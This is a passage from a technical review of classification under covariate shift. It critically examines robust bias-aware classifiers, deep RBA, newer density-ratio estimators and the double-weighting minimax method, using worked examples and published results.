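A domain classifier can also be too accurate for this purpose. Suppose again that every input variable shifts by one standard deviation. With equal sample sizes, the best possible domain classifier is right for 69% of inputs when there is one variable, 94% when there are ten and 99.98% when there are fifty. A nearly perfect domain classifier gives almost every test input a D close to 0, and so an α close to 0. These values are correct, but they produce the nearly uniform predictions described earlier.

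Overfitting produces the same result when that result is wrong. If there are more variables than inputs in the pool, even a linear classifier can usually separate the two samples perfectly, whether or not their distributions differ. Suppose D is 0.999 at a typical training input and 0.001 at a typical test input. If the weighted score is 2 at the training input, the weighted classifier gives "+" a probability of 0.5000005 at a test input with the same unweighted score.

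Regularizing the domain classifier pulls D towards the middle of its range and α towards 1, which makes the predictions more informative. It also moves the estimate away from the true ratio when the distributions are far apart. Regularization helped in the noisy-digit experiments in the 2017 kernel paper.

### Learning the ratio and the labels together

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020) applied the RBA formula to deep image classifiers in *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift*. They call the approach distributionally robust learning, but it is called "deep RBA" here to show its link to the 2014 method, which co-author Anqi Liu proposed with Ziebart.

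The system has two neural networks. The first turns an image x into a vector of features φ(x), and its last layer holds a vector of parameters θ_y for each class y. The second is a domain classifier with two outputs, τ_tr(x) and τ_te(x), which sum to 1. The prediction is

P(y|x) ∝ exp( (τ_tr(x) / τ_te(x)) θ_y·φ(x) ).

Each training batch contains equal numbers of training and test images, so the correction for sample sizes is 1. The ratio is differentiable with respect to the domain classifier's parameters, so the label loss can help train the domain classifier. In the earlier methods, the developer fixed the ratio before fitting the label classifier.

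Training minimizes the sum of the expected test log loss for the class labels and the log loss for the origin of each image. For each batch, the procedure is:

1. Update the domain classifier using gradients from both losses.
2. Compute the class predictions with the new ratio.
3. Update φ and θ using only training images and their labels. As in the 2014 method, the change from the test to the training distribution removes the need for test labels.

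In the experiments, the researchers updated the domain classifier only once every five batches.

They also added a term that penalizes confidence in a class, with a strength r between 0 and 1. During training, the term raises the true class's score if the weighted score is below 1 and lowers it if the weighted score is above 1. At prediction time, the formula adds the same constant to every class's score, which has no effect, and divides every score by 1 + r. This division by up to 2 makes the final predictions less confident, on top of the effect of α.

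The derivation is weaker than in 2014 because the proof for the extra term assumes that the predictor's best reply is to copy the adversary's probabilities. This holds for ordinary log loss, but if errors on one class carry extra weight, the best reply shifts probability towards that class. The worst-case guarantee therefore does not automatically extend to the version with r above 0.

The other weak step is the one that adjusts the ratio using the label loss. The appendix of an earlier version, *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), removes the unknown test labels by cancelling the test density against the ratio. This is valid only if the ratio is the true one, but the ratio is what this step is adjusting. The remaining gradient is proportional to the average class score under the network's own predictions. Adding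 the same constant to every class's score would change the gradient without changing any prediction, so the gradient is a poor guide to what the ratio should be. The appendix also omits a minus sign from the gradient for τ_te.

### Calibration on shifted images

Wang and colleagues tested calibration on four pairs of image collections:

- Office31 contains office objects from online product pages and two kinds of camera. The classifier trains on one source and predicts on another.
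- Office-Home contains everyday objects in several styles, such as product photographs and artwork.
- VisDA2017 has 12 categories. The training images are computer renderings and the test images are photographs.
- ImageNetV2 is a newer test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Their main measure was expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight. They compared deep RBA with a "source-only" network, trained in the ordinary way on the training images, and with temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one number chosen on labelled data. The earlier version gives these results for VisDA2017:

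| Method | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 9.58% | 55.04% |
| Temperature scaling, tuned on test labels | 2.14% | 77.07% |
| Deep RBA | 2.15% | 62.84% |

Deep RBA cut the calibration error by more than three quarters without test labels, and matched a method that used them. But temperature scaling cannot change which class has the highest score, so it cannot raise accuracy from 55% to 77%. The middle row must therefore come from a different network than the source-only row, which makes that comparison hard to interpret.

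In charts for Office31, Office-Home and VisDA2017, deep RBA was closer to perfect calibration than the source-only network, temperature scaling and VADA, a method for adapting networks to new image collections. Where deep RBA was still miscalibrated, it was mostly underconfident.

The ImageNetV2 results look stronger. Wang and colleagues grouped the images by human selection frequency, the share of annotators who recognized an image as its labelled class. For the hardest images, those with a frequency below 0.2, the ECE was 0.269 for the source-only network, 0.262 with temperature scaling and 0.013 for deep RBA. In the other four groups, deep RBA's ECE was between 0.001 and 0.004.

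Those last figures look too small. The researchers evaluated on half of ImageNetV2, or 5,000 images, an average of 1,000 per group. Even a perfectly calibrated network with 70% accuracy on 1,000 images would typically have an ECE of about 0.012 by chance, and more once the images were split into 15 bins. The researchers may have computed this ECE on an unusual scale.

### Choosing which predictions to trust as labels

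Better confidence estimates help when a network trains on its own predictions. In self-training, the network predicts labels for the test images, adds the most confident predictions to the training data as "pseudo-labels", and trains again. Confident errors are harmful because the network learns from them. A positive α never changes the predicted class for an image, but it changes which images rank as most confident, and so which pseudo-labels enter the training set.

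Wang and colleagues treated each round of self-training as a new shift and counted the pseudo-labelled images as training data. The table shows accuracy on VisDA2017. CBST and CRST are earlier self-training methods. In the last column, every method starts from ASG, a network that uses knowledge from ImageNet to generalize better from renderings to photographs.

| Method | Ordinary start | ASG start |
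|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 52.4% | 61.17% |
| CBST | 76.4% | 82.23% |
| CRST | 78.1% | 84.21% |
| Deep RBA with self-training | 83.75% | 85.25% |

The lead over CRST is 5.65 percentage points with the ordinary start but only about one point with the better one. Another entry, which combined CBST with a method for aligning the two sets of features, reached 82.4% with the ordinary start. The 2023 conference version acknowledges two newer methods with higher accuracy, neither of which estimates uncertainty.

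The most direct evidence on the density ratio comes from an ablation in which Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time, setting r to 0 in one run and fixing the ratio at 1 in another. They report that either component alone neither improved nor harmed performance, and that only the combination improved it. The 2014 formula with a learned ratio therefore did not improve performance on its own in this task.

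They also added deep RBA to FixMatch, a method that trains on pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold. With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and unlabelled images from STL-10, accuracy on STL-10 rose from 59.6% to 69.4%. With 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images, it rose from 23.5% to 63.7%. With labelled handwritten digits and unlabelled photographs of house numbers, accuracy on the house numbers rose from 26.5% to 31.0%, which is still low for ten classes. However, the deep RBA runs started from networks that FixMatch had already trained. For STL-10, the best starting network came from ordinary FixMatch training, which uses unlabelled CIFAR-10 images that the baseline did not have, so part of the gain may come from those images.

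### Whether the learned ratios are density ratios

Wang and colleagues support their ratios with examples and with human judgments. In one pair of VisDA2017 photographs of trains, a clear image had a ratio of 2.232 and a cluttered one had a ratio of 1.004. For an unweighted log-odds of 2, these ratios would give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.88. Their broader claim is that images which people find hard to recognize have smaller ratios. The appendix of the earlier version reports the average ratio in each group of ImageNetV2 images for four network designs:

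| Human selection frequency | AlexNet | VGG-19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2.583 | 1.138 | 2.060 | 0.686 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.326 | 2.206 | 2.064 | 0.693 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3.315 | 1.760 | 2.072 | 0.692 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3.197 | 1.688 | 2.074 | 0.692 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 4.089 | 1.557 | 2.072 | 0.693 |

AlexNet, the oldest design, fits the claim reasonably well. For VGG-19, the hardest images have the lowest ratio, but among the other images the ratio falls as they become easier to recognize. For ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the average ratios of the groups differ by about 1% or less, too little to alter a prediction noticeably. The ImageNetV2 calibration results came from DenseNet121, so most of the improvement probably came from lowering confidence on all images, and little from telling hard images from easy ones.

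The same table shows that the estimates cannot be true density ratios. The average of p_tr(x)/p_te(x) over the test distribution is the sum of p_tr(x) over all possible test inputs, which is at most 1. For ResNet50, the average estimate is above 2 in every group of test images, and for AlexNet it is above 2.5. The true ratio also depends only on the two collections of images, yet the four designs produced averages from about 0.7 to more than 3.

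Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weights trained in this way lose their original properties as density ratios, and they warn against using them where true ratios are essential. They say the weights generally lie between 0.1 and 10, and attribute this to the label loss.

### What the confidence guarantee then rests on

The mathematical guarantee from 2014 does not cover deep RBA. It holds only if p_te(x) α(x) equals p_tr(x), and the learned ratio measurably violates this condition. It also requires fixed features, so that the adversary has to match known averages, but training deep RBA changes φ and the ratio together.

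On VisDA2017, using the exact density ratio α would make RBA useless. Renderings are easy to distinguish from photographs, so the true α at a photograph would be close to 0, and RBA would give each of the 12 categories a probability of about 1/12. Deep RBA avoids this because it overestimates α at photographs.

The method is better understood as a learned adjustment of confidence for each input, and Wang and colleagues themselves compare α to a separate temperature for each image. The evidence for it is then its calibration on labelled test images. This supports the method on those datasets, but a developer facing a new shift without test labels cannot check whether the calibration carries over, and the entropy of the predictions no longer bounds the loss.

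The covariate shift assumption is also uncertain here, because it has to hold for the learned features as well as the images, and two images with the same features can belong to different classes. Wang and colleagues tracked a measure that is zero when the assumption holds for the features. This measure was above zero at first and shrank during self-training.

All of these tests use image classifiers, so they offer no direct evidence about language models.

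### Better estimators of the ratio

Recent work has improved ratio estimation, but most of it estimates the training weight β(x) = p_te(x)/p_tr(x). Inverting the result gives an estimate of α(x), but not necessarily a good one. If β is 0.01 and its estimate is 0.001, the error of 0.009 barely affects an average, but the estimate of α is 1,000 when the true value is 100. Guarantees on the average error in β therefore do little to limit the error in α where training inputs far outnumber test inputs, which is where RBA is most confident.

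Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, deal with ratios that have no upper limit. Their first step is to estimate a relative ratio, which compares the test density with a mixture of both densities:

ρ(x) = p_te(x) / ((1 − a) p_tr(x) + a p_te(x)).

The first step estimates ρ, which standard kernel methods can do because ρ never exceeds 1/a for a mixing coefficient a between 0 and 1. The second step caps the estimate, and the third converts it back to β using β = (1 − a)ρ / (1 − aρ). The estimate of ρ provably converges at the best possible rate if ρ is smooth enough. A regression weighted by the resulting β also converges at a nearly optimal rate if β has finite moments above the second and there is enough unlabelled data.

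Capping β at D keeps α from falling below 1/D, but α needs an upper limit, which the cap does not provide. With a = 1/2, α equals (2 − ρ)/ρ. An error that lowers ρ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises α from 19 to 39, while an error that raises ρ from 1.9 to 1.95 lowers α only from 0.053 to 0.026. A developer could instead swap the two samples and estimate α directly. The result on estimating the ratio would then apply if α met the same conditions. The result on weighted regression would not apply, because RBA puts the ratio in an exponent instead of multiplying a loss by it.

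*Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the difficulty of estimating the ratio when there are many variables. Older estimators sum fixed basis functions of all the variables, and the number of functions needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a ratio with two degrees of smoothness and an error of 0.1, the growth rate implies on the order of 10 functions for two variables and 100,000 for ten. In the paper's experiments, two standard estimators recovered the pattern of the ratio with two variables but did much worse with ten.

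Their alternative approximates the ratio by a product of one-dimensional functions,

β(x) ≈ f₁(a₁·x) · f₂(a₂·x) · … · f_K(a_K·x).

Each step finds the direction a_k and the curve f_k along it that most improve the product so far. This suits the earlier example with ten shifted variables, where β depends only on their sum, so one direction is enough. The paper proves that each step converges as the samples grow if the previous steps were accurate, and reports better results than existing methods in several applications, including covariate shift.

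α also has the product form, since the reciprocal of a product is the product of the reciprocals, and the developer can again swap the samples. But the estimator replaces negative values of each curve with the smallest positive value found, so inverting β gives an arbitrary, large α at those inputs. The estimator also doesn't solve what the paper calls the density-chasm problem, in which two distributions lie so far apart that few examples fall between them to estimate how the ratio changes. And with many shifted variables, even a more accurate estimate would bring α close to 0 at most test inputs.

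Another approach is to constrain the weights as a whole. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, train a network to estimate β and require the estimates to average 1 over the training inputs. They can also require the weighted training averages of chosen functions to equal their test averages, and they penalize a large second moment of the weights to keep the effective sample size from falling too low.

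Enabe and Provasi prove that, for a loss between 0 and C, using a wrong density ratio β biases the estimated test loss by at most C times the average absolute error in β. They add a bound on sampling error that stays valid however often the developer checks it during training. In tests on artificial data and public tabular datasets, they report lower test error than unweighted training and older ratio estimators. One of their bounds held less often than guaranteed, and its failures correlated with how much label frequencies changed between the training and test data. They attribute this to a violation of the covariate shift assumption.

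The bias bound does not apply to RBA, because an error in α changes the prediction itself and log loss has no upper limit. But similar constraints hold for RBA if the test distribution covers the training distribution. The average of α over test inputs must be 1, and for any function g, the test average of α(x) g(x) must equal the training average of g(x). A developer can check both with unlabelled data, and the first check would have shown that the ResNet50 ratios above were wrong.

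The second condition could restore part of the guarantee. The gap L − H is zero whenever α̂ satisfies this condition for the function h in the gap's formula, even if α̂ is wrong at individual inputs. The developer cannot impose the condition for h itself, because h contains the unknown label probabilities, but could impose it for the classifier's features and their products, hoping that some combination of them comes close to h.

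## Where test-time weighting fails, and the 2023 remedy of weighting both sides

The RBA classifier has faults even when the developer knows the density ratio exactly. In 2023, Segovia-Martín and colleagues described two. Some training inputs may be impossible in the test distribution, which leaves α undefined there, and others may be so rare at test time that α is huge. Importance weighting fails in the opposite cases, when test inputs are missing from the training distribution or rare in it. The researchers proposed double weighting, which combines a training weight with a test weight so that neither has to be large.

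### Training inputs that cannot occur at test time

RBA relies on the identity

E_te[α(x) f(x, y)] = E_tr[f(x, y)].

As noted earlier, this requires every possible training input to be possible at test time too. The following three cells violate the condition.

| Cell | Training share | Test share | True chance of "+" | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | undefined | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
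| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | undefined |

As in the two-cell example, the only feature is 1 for "+" and 0 for "−". The training share of "+" is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. But the test average of α(x) f(x, y) is only 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1, because cell 1 never occurs at test time and α is 0 in cell 3. If a developer assumes the identity holds and fits the classifier on test inputs, the whole 0.4 has to come from cell 2. The classifier then gives "+" a probability of 0.8 in that cell, where the true probability is 0.2.

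The 2014 procedure averages its predictions over training inputs, so it avoids this error. But if the developer replaces the undefined α in cell 1 with a very large number, a tiny θ can match the training share by changing the prediction in cell 1 alone, while the predictions in cells 2 and 3 stay at 0.5. The classifier then learns nothing from cell 2, which supplies half of the training examples and half of the test inputs.

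Importance weighting ignores cell 1 and correctly learns the rate of 0.2 in cell 2. It then predicts 0.2 in cell 3 as well, where it has no examples and the true chance is 0.8.

### Large test weights

Moving a few inputs between the cells satisfies both support conditions but barely improves the RBA predictions. If the training shares are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the test shares are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, the test weights are 50, 1 and 0.02.

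With exact averages, RBA gives "+" a probability of 0.32 in cell 1 and 0.50 in the other two cells, to two decimal places. Its test loss is 1.00 bits, the same as a uniform guess. Only the prediction in cell 1 differs noticeably from 0.5, and it applies to 1% of the test inputs and favours the less likely label.

The classifier can also be overconfident in cell 1. If the true chance of "+" were 0.7 in all three cells, RBA would predict 0.89 in cell 1, 0.51 in cell 2 and 0.50 in cell 3. Cell 2 is equally common in both distributions (α = 1), so there is no reason for caution there. RBA still predicts almost uniformly in cell 2 because the large α in cell 1 makes it easy to match the average by changing the prediction in cell 1.

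Importance weighting works poorly for cell 3, where β is 50. Only 1% of the training examples come from this cell, but they carry half of the total weight, so the effective sample size is 3.9% of n.

### Deriving the two weights

Segovia-Martín and colleagues start from a more general identity. For any function f,

E_te[α(x) f(x, y)] = E_tr[β(x) f(x, y)]

whenever α(x) p_te(x) = β(x) p_tr(x) at every input. Importance weighting satisfies this condition with α = 1, and RBA satisfies it with β = 1. Many other pairs of weights also do. The paper proposes

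α(x) = min(C p_tr(x) / p_te(x), 1) and β(x) = min(p_te(x) / p_tr(x), C),

where C is a positive number that the developer chooses. To check the condition, multiply α by p_te and β by p_tr. Both products equal the smaller of p_te(x) and C p_tr(x).

The training weight β never exceeds C, and the test weight α never exceeds 1. Where an input is more than C times as common at test time as in training, the method caps β at C and lowers α to compensate. Elsewhere, α is 1 and β is the ordinary importance weight. The method needs neither support condition, because β is 0 at inputs that occur only in training and α is 0 at inputs that occur only at test time.

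This is a special case of the generalization distribution that Liu and Ziebart introduced in 2014. Normalizing min(p_te(x), C p_tr(x)) gives a p_gen, and the two weights are p_gen/p_te and p_gen/p_tr, up to a common factor that θ absorbs. The method is importance weighting when C is at least the maximum of p_te/p_tr. If C is below the minimum, β is constant and the method is RBA.

With C = 1, double weighting does well in the version of the three-cell example where both support conditions hold:

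| Method | Prediction in cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Test log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of "+" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Importance weighting | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| RBA | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Double weighting | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Double weighting learns the rate in cell 2, where both samples have plenty of inputs, and its prediction stays close to uniform in cell 3. In the original version, with no overlap outside cell 2, it predicts exactly 0.2 in cell 2 and 0.5 in cell 3. Staying near uniform increases the loss if the pattern in cell 2 extends to cell 3. If the true chance of "+" in cell 3 were 0.2, double weighting would have a loss of 0.86 bits, compared with 0.73 for importance weighting.

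The weights and probabilities below are for the two normal distributions centred on 0 and 1, with C = 2 and the score fixed at 2x.

| Input x | β, importance weighting | β, double weighting | α, RBA | α, double weighting | Probability of favoured label, RBA | The same, double weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
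| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 4.48 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.88 |
| −2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 12.2 | 1 | almost exactly 1 | 0.98 |

The cap takes effect above x = 1.19 and raises the effective sample size from 37% of n to 63%. Double weighting also removes RBA's extreme confidence on the left, although an α of 1 still leaves the ordinary logistic curve, with its high confidence where training examples are scarce.

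### The minimax risk classifier

Segovia-Martín and colleagues put these weights into a minimax risk classifier, a prediction rule that minimizes the worst-case expected loss over a set of possible distributions. The game is the same as RBA's, with the adversary's options now depending on both weights. The test inputs follow p_te(x), and the test average of α(x) f(x, y) must lie within a tolerance λ of

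c = (1/n) Σ β(xᵢ) f(xᵢ, yᵢ),

the weighted average over the n training examples. Each feature has its own tolerance. For log loss, the developer finds θ by minimizing

−θ·c + E_te[log Σ_y exp(α(x) θ·f(x, y))] + λ·|θ|.

If c is exact, the first two terms are the expected test log loss. The last term penalizes parameters for features whose averages are uncertain. The expectation involves no labels, so the developer can average it over unlabelled test inputs. A similar formula covers 0-1 loss, and for two labels it gives the straight-line rule described earlier.

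The minimum value of this objective is the minimax risk. For 0-1 loss, it is an upper bound on the classifier's error if the set contains the true distribution, as *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) explains. Segovia-Martín and colleagues adapted proofs from *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* (2022) and related work. That earlier work assumed that training and test data come from the same distribution.

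With 0-1 loss, the bound applies to a rule that picks labels at random with the calculated probabilities, but most users take the most probable label. *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* (2023) gives a guarantee for that case, but it allows up to twice the error, because the random rule gives the true label a probability of at most one half whenever another label ranks first. A minimax risk of 0.3 therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.6 when users take the most probable label.

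The theory also assumes that the developer knows p_te(x), but the practical algorithm uses a finite sample of test inputs instead. *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (2020) criticizes earlier methods for a similar step, because a set of distributions restricted to the sampled inputs cannot contain the true distribution. At best, the calculated bound covers the test inputs used in fitting, not inputs that arrive later. That may be enough for a developer with one fixed batch to label.

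### Kernel mean matching with two sets of weights

The algorithm does not estimate either density. It extends kernel mean matching, a method that Gretton and his co-authors had used to find training weights. The idea is to choose the weights so that the training inputs have the same average features as the test inputs. If the features were x and x², for example, the weighted training sample would have to match the mean and the mean square of the test sample. A kernel extends this to a very long list of features. Writing K(x) for the feature vector that the kernel implies, and z₁ to z_t for the test inputs, the method minimizes

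‖ (1/t) Σ K(zⱼ) − (1/n) Σ βᵢ K(xᵢ) ‖².

The weights must lie between 0 and a chosen maximum, and their average must be close to 1.

The double-weighted version multiplies each K(zⱼ) by its own test weight αⱼ and solves for both sets of weights at once. Let β_max be the largest value of p_te/p_tr, and let D, at least 1, be a setting that controls the compromise. The constraints are:

- Each βᵢ lies between 0 and β_max/√D.
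- Each αⱼ lies between 0 and 1.
- The averages of the two sets of weights are close to each other.
- The root-mean-square distance of the αⱼ from 1 is at most 1 − 1/√D.

Without the last constraint, setting every weight to zero would give a perfect match. When D is 1, the constraint forces every αⱼ to be 1, which restores ordinary kernel mean matching. It allows a distance of up to 0.5 when D is 4 and up to 0.9 when D is 100.

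The public library code, *Source code for MRCpy.dwgcs* (Segovia-Martin, 2023), defaults to D = 4 and a maximum weight of 1,000. The cap on β is then 500, which has no effect on small samples. With 100 training examples, for example, the constraint on the averages already keeps every weight below 200. At these settings, D mainly determines how far α may fall.

The procedure returns a test weight only for the inputs it was given, so a probability for a new input requires another weight calculation.

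The paper chooses D by fitting the classifier at several values of D and keeping the classifier with the lowest minimax risk. That classifier may not have the lowest actual loss, because the tolerances are only just large enough to leave the adversary a permitted rule.

### The claim of a larger effective sample size

The main theoretical claim is that double weighting multiplies the effective sample size by D. The cap is C = β_max/√D. With zero tolerance, the paper's bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

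test loss ≤ R∞ + M ‖θ∞ − θ*‖ √(2 β_max² log(2/δ) / (Dn)).

Here θ* is the fitted parameter vector, θ∞ is the vector that exact averages would give, and M bounds the size of the features. R∞ is the minimax risk with exact averages. The square root depends on the amount of data only through Dn, so the estimation term is the same as for importance weighting with D times as many examples. The proof uses a bound for a single average. Covering m features together would replace log(2/δ) with log(2m/δ), which does not change the role of D.

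The bound depends on the largest possible weight, while the effective sample size depends on all the weights. In the three-cell example with full support, β_max is 50, so C = 1 corresponds to D = 2,500. The effective sample size rises from 3.9% of n to 52%, a factor of 13. It cannot exceed n, so no choice of weights could raise it by a factor of more than about 25. In the example with two normal distributions, β_max is infinite and the bound does not apply.

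Part of the improvement in the bound can come from a change of scale. Suppose the developer divides every weight from ordinary kernel mean matching by √D and sets every α to 1/√D. These weights satisfy all the constraints above. The squared mismatch between the two samples falls by a factor of D, and so does the variance of the weighted averages. But θ grows by a factor of √D, and the predictions don't change. The term ‖θ∞ − θ*‖ in the bound also grows by √D, which cancels the gain.

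The paper also proves that, with high probability, the mismatch between the two weighted samples is at most a constant times √(β_max²/(Dn) + 1/t). The 1/t term, where t is the number of test inputs, does not depend on D, so in this bound double weighting cannot make up for a small test sample.

More importantly, R∞ depends on α, so it may rise even as better estimates reduce the distance to it. The two-cell example shows this, with C = 2 and therefore D = 16. The columns for 50 examples use the sample described earlier, with 36 "+" labels among 45 examples from A, and average the loss over the possible labels of the five examples from B.

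| Method | Effective sample size | Loss, chances 0.8 and 0.8, exact averages | The same, 50 examples | Loss, chances 0.8 and 0.2, exact averages | The same, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 16% of n | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Double weighting | 36% of n | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| RBA | 100% of n | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Sampling error adds less to the loss under double weighting than under importance weighting, but importance weighting still has the lower loss in both situations because its loss with exact averages was lower. When the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, double weighting is also worse than RBA. C = 2 produces the compromise distribution discussed earlier, in which the two cells cancel and every prediction is 0.5. In the three-cell example, however, double weighting had the lowest loss even with exact averages. A developer therefore cannot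 decide whether to use the method from the effective sample size alone.

### The synthetic study

Segovia-Martín and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial data with two input variables and known densities. The inputs form two round clusters with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred on (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0). A setting δ controls the shift by changing the share of inputs in each cluster:

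| δ | Training share, left and right | Test share, left and right | Largest β near a cluster | Largest α near a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.95, 0.05 | 2.1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.20 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.55, 0.45 | 11 | 2.1 |

The study also used δ = 0.1, 0.35 and 0.4, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each of the six values, with 100 training and 100 test examples. At δ = 0.05, RBA should perform poorly because many training examples come from a cluster that is rare at test time. At δ = 0.45, importance weighting should perform poorly because the left cluster supplies about 5 of the 100 training examples but more than half of the test inputs.

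In the paper's box plots of classification error, each single-weight method did poorly at its unfavourable end, while double weighting adapted to both ends. This is the clearest test of the two weights, since no method had to estimate the ratio.

The study tests large density ratios, not regions where one distribution has zero density. The paper describes the two ends as cases where one support does not contain the other, but strictly, a normal distribution gives positive density to every input, so both support conditions hold throughout.

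The labels also follow a simple rule without noise. An input belongs to the first class when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The features include the product x₁x₂, so a score proportional to it classifies every input correctly in both distributions. Data are often weighted because the model cannot fit the whole input space, but that reason does not apply here.

### The 21 real-data scenarios

The second study used four tabular datasets and one collection of text:

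- Blood has 748 examples with 3 input variables.
- Breast cancer has 683 examples with 9 input variables.
- Haberman has 306 examples with 3 input variables.
- Ringnorm has 7,400 examples with 20 input variables.
- 20 Newsgroups contains messages from online discussion groups. It provides five tasks with two topics each, such as computing against science. The training and test messages come from different periods, so the shift is natural.

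For each tabular dataset, the researchers created four shifts by sampling according to the median of one of the first three variables or of the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. The sampling probability was 0.7 for training and 0.3 for testing. Each newsgroup task used 1,000 features, 1,000 training messages and 1,000 test messages. They repeated every scenario on 100 random splits.

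The comparison included two forms of importance weighting that produce less extreme weights. Flattening takes the square root of the density ratio. Relative weighting, computed with RuLSIF, uses the relative ratio described earlier with a mixing coefficient of 1/2, so no weight exceeds 2. The table shows the published classification errors, averaged over the scenarios in each dataset. The double weighting results use 0-1 loss and the value of D that gave the lowest minimax risk.

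| Dataset | Importance weighting | Relative weighting | RBA | Kernel mean matching | Double weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 46.3% | 33.3% | 39.3% | 34.3% | 32.5% |
| Breast cancer | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Haberman | 42.5% | 31.0% | 39.5% | 36.8% | 30.5% |
| Ringnorm | 28.8% | 25.0% | 26.5% | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 40.4% | 40.2% | 41.2% | 38.4% | 17.0% |

RBA had a lower mean error than plain importance weighting in 11 of the 21 scenarios and a higher one in 8, with 2 ties. It was never the best method. Only two of the differences exceed both methods' standard deviations across splits, and RBA had the lower error in both cases. Its error was 34% against 55% on Blood with a shift in the first variable, and 26% against 32% on Ringnorm with a shift in the principal component.

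These figures do not test RBA's main purpose. On real data, the paper reports only classification error, not log loss or calibration, and a test weight barely affects which label ranks first. The table also omits an unweighted classifier, so it does not show whether importance weighting or RBA improved on one.

Double weighting had the lowest or joint lowest error in 17 scenarios. It beat ordinary kernel mean matching, its closest relative, in 20 scenarios and tied with it in one. But its lead over relative weighting was slight in the 16 scenarios outside the newsgroup tasks. It won 9, lost 4 and tied 3, and the two methods' errors never differed by more than three percentage points. No difference exceeds either method's standard deviation, although a mean over 100 splits is more precise than any single split.

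The artificial shifts were also mild. If inputs on the other side of the median had the complementary probabilities, the true density ratio was 0.43 or 2.33. Both support conditions then held, and importance weighting with the true ratio would have had an effective sample size of 57% of n. Weights of that size do not explain why importance weighting misclassified 55% of inputs on Blood when the first variable shifted. Relative weighting, which also weights only the training data, misclassified 29%. The difference may come from the ratio estimates, since importance weighting and RBA used log-linear models of the ratio while relative weighting used a kernel method.

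Another reason for caution is that every method in the study misclassified at least 28% of test examples in every scenario on the Blood and Haberman datasets, while always choosing the more common label would misclassify about 24% of each full dataset. The comparison is rough because biased sampling may have changed the share of each label in the test samples.

### Where the newsgroup gains came from

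On the newsgroup tasks, double weighting had errors between 11% and 22%, compared with 34% to 43% for the other methods. An appendix reports its error at ten fixed values of D. At D = 1, all test weights are 1 and the training weights come from ordinary kernel mean matching, but the method still uses the minimax classifier and its tolerances, as the published library code confirms. Comparing kernel mean matching with double weighting at D = 1 therefore shows the effect of changing the classifier, and comparing D = 1 with the chosen D shows the effect of adding test weights.

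| Newsgroup task | Kernel mean matching | Minimax classifier, D = 1 | Double weighting, chosen D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing or science | 40% | 25% | 22% |
| Computing or talk | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Recreation or science | 41% | 19% | 17% |
| Recreation or talk | 38% | 18% | 15% |
| Science or talk | 39% | 22% | 20% |

The error fell by 21 percentage points on average, and 18 of those points had already appeared at D = 1. Weighting both sides accounts for only about 15% of the improvement.

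Better ratio estimation probably doesn't explain the other 85%, because both methods obtain their training weights by kernel mean matching. The choice of loss doesn't explain it either, since the log loss version had the same five errors at D = 1. The remaining possible explanations are regularization and the use of test inputs in fitting. With 1,000 features and 1,000 training messages, a linear classifier can easily fit noise. The minimax classifier limits this through its tolerances. For example, if a feature is zero in every sampled test message, its test average is zero whatever the labels are. The tolerance must then cover the whole training average, which removes any benefit from using that feature.

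The other methods also did surprisingly badly. Always choosing the more common topic would be wrong for about 45% of messages, and all five baselines had average error rates between 38% and 41%, whatever their weights. This suggests a shared weakness in how they fitted the data. According to the paper, their regularization was tuned as shown in the appendix, but the appendix does not describe the tuning. Giving the baselines the same feature-by-feature penalty would help settle the question.

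The tabular datasets provide better evidence that the test weights help. On these datasets, the minimax classifier at D = 1 was usually no better than kernel mean matching. Allowing α to vary lowered the error by 10 or 11 percentage points in all four Haberman scenarios and by 2 to 5 points on Blood. The chosen D never gave a higher error than D = 1 in the 21 scenarios.

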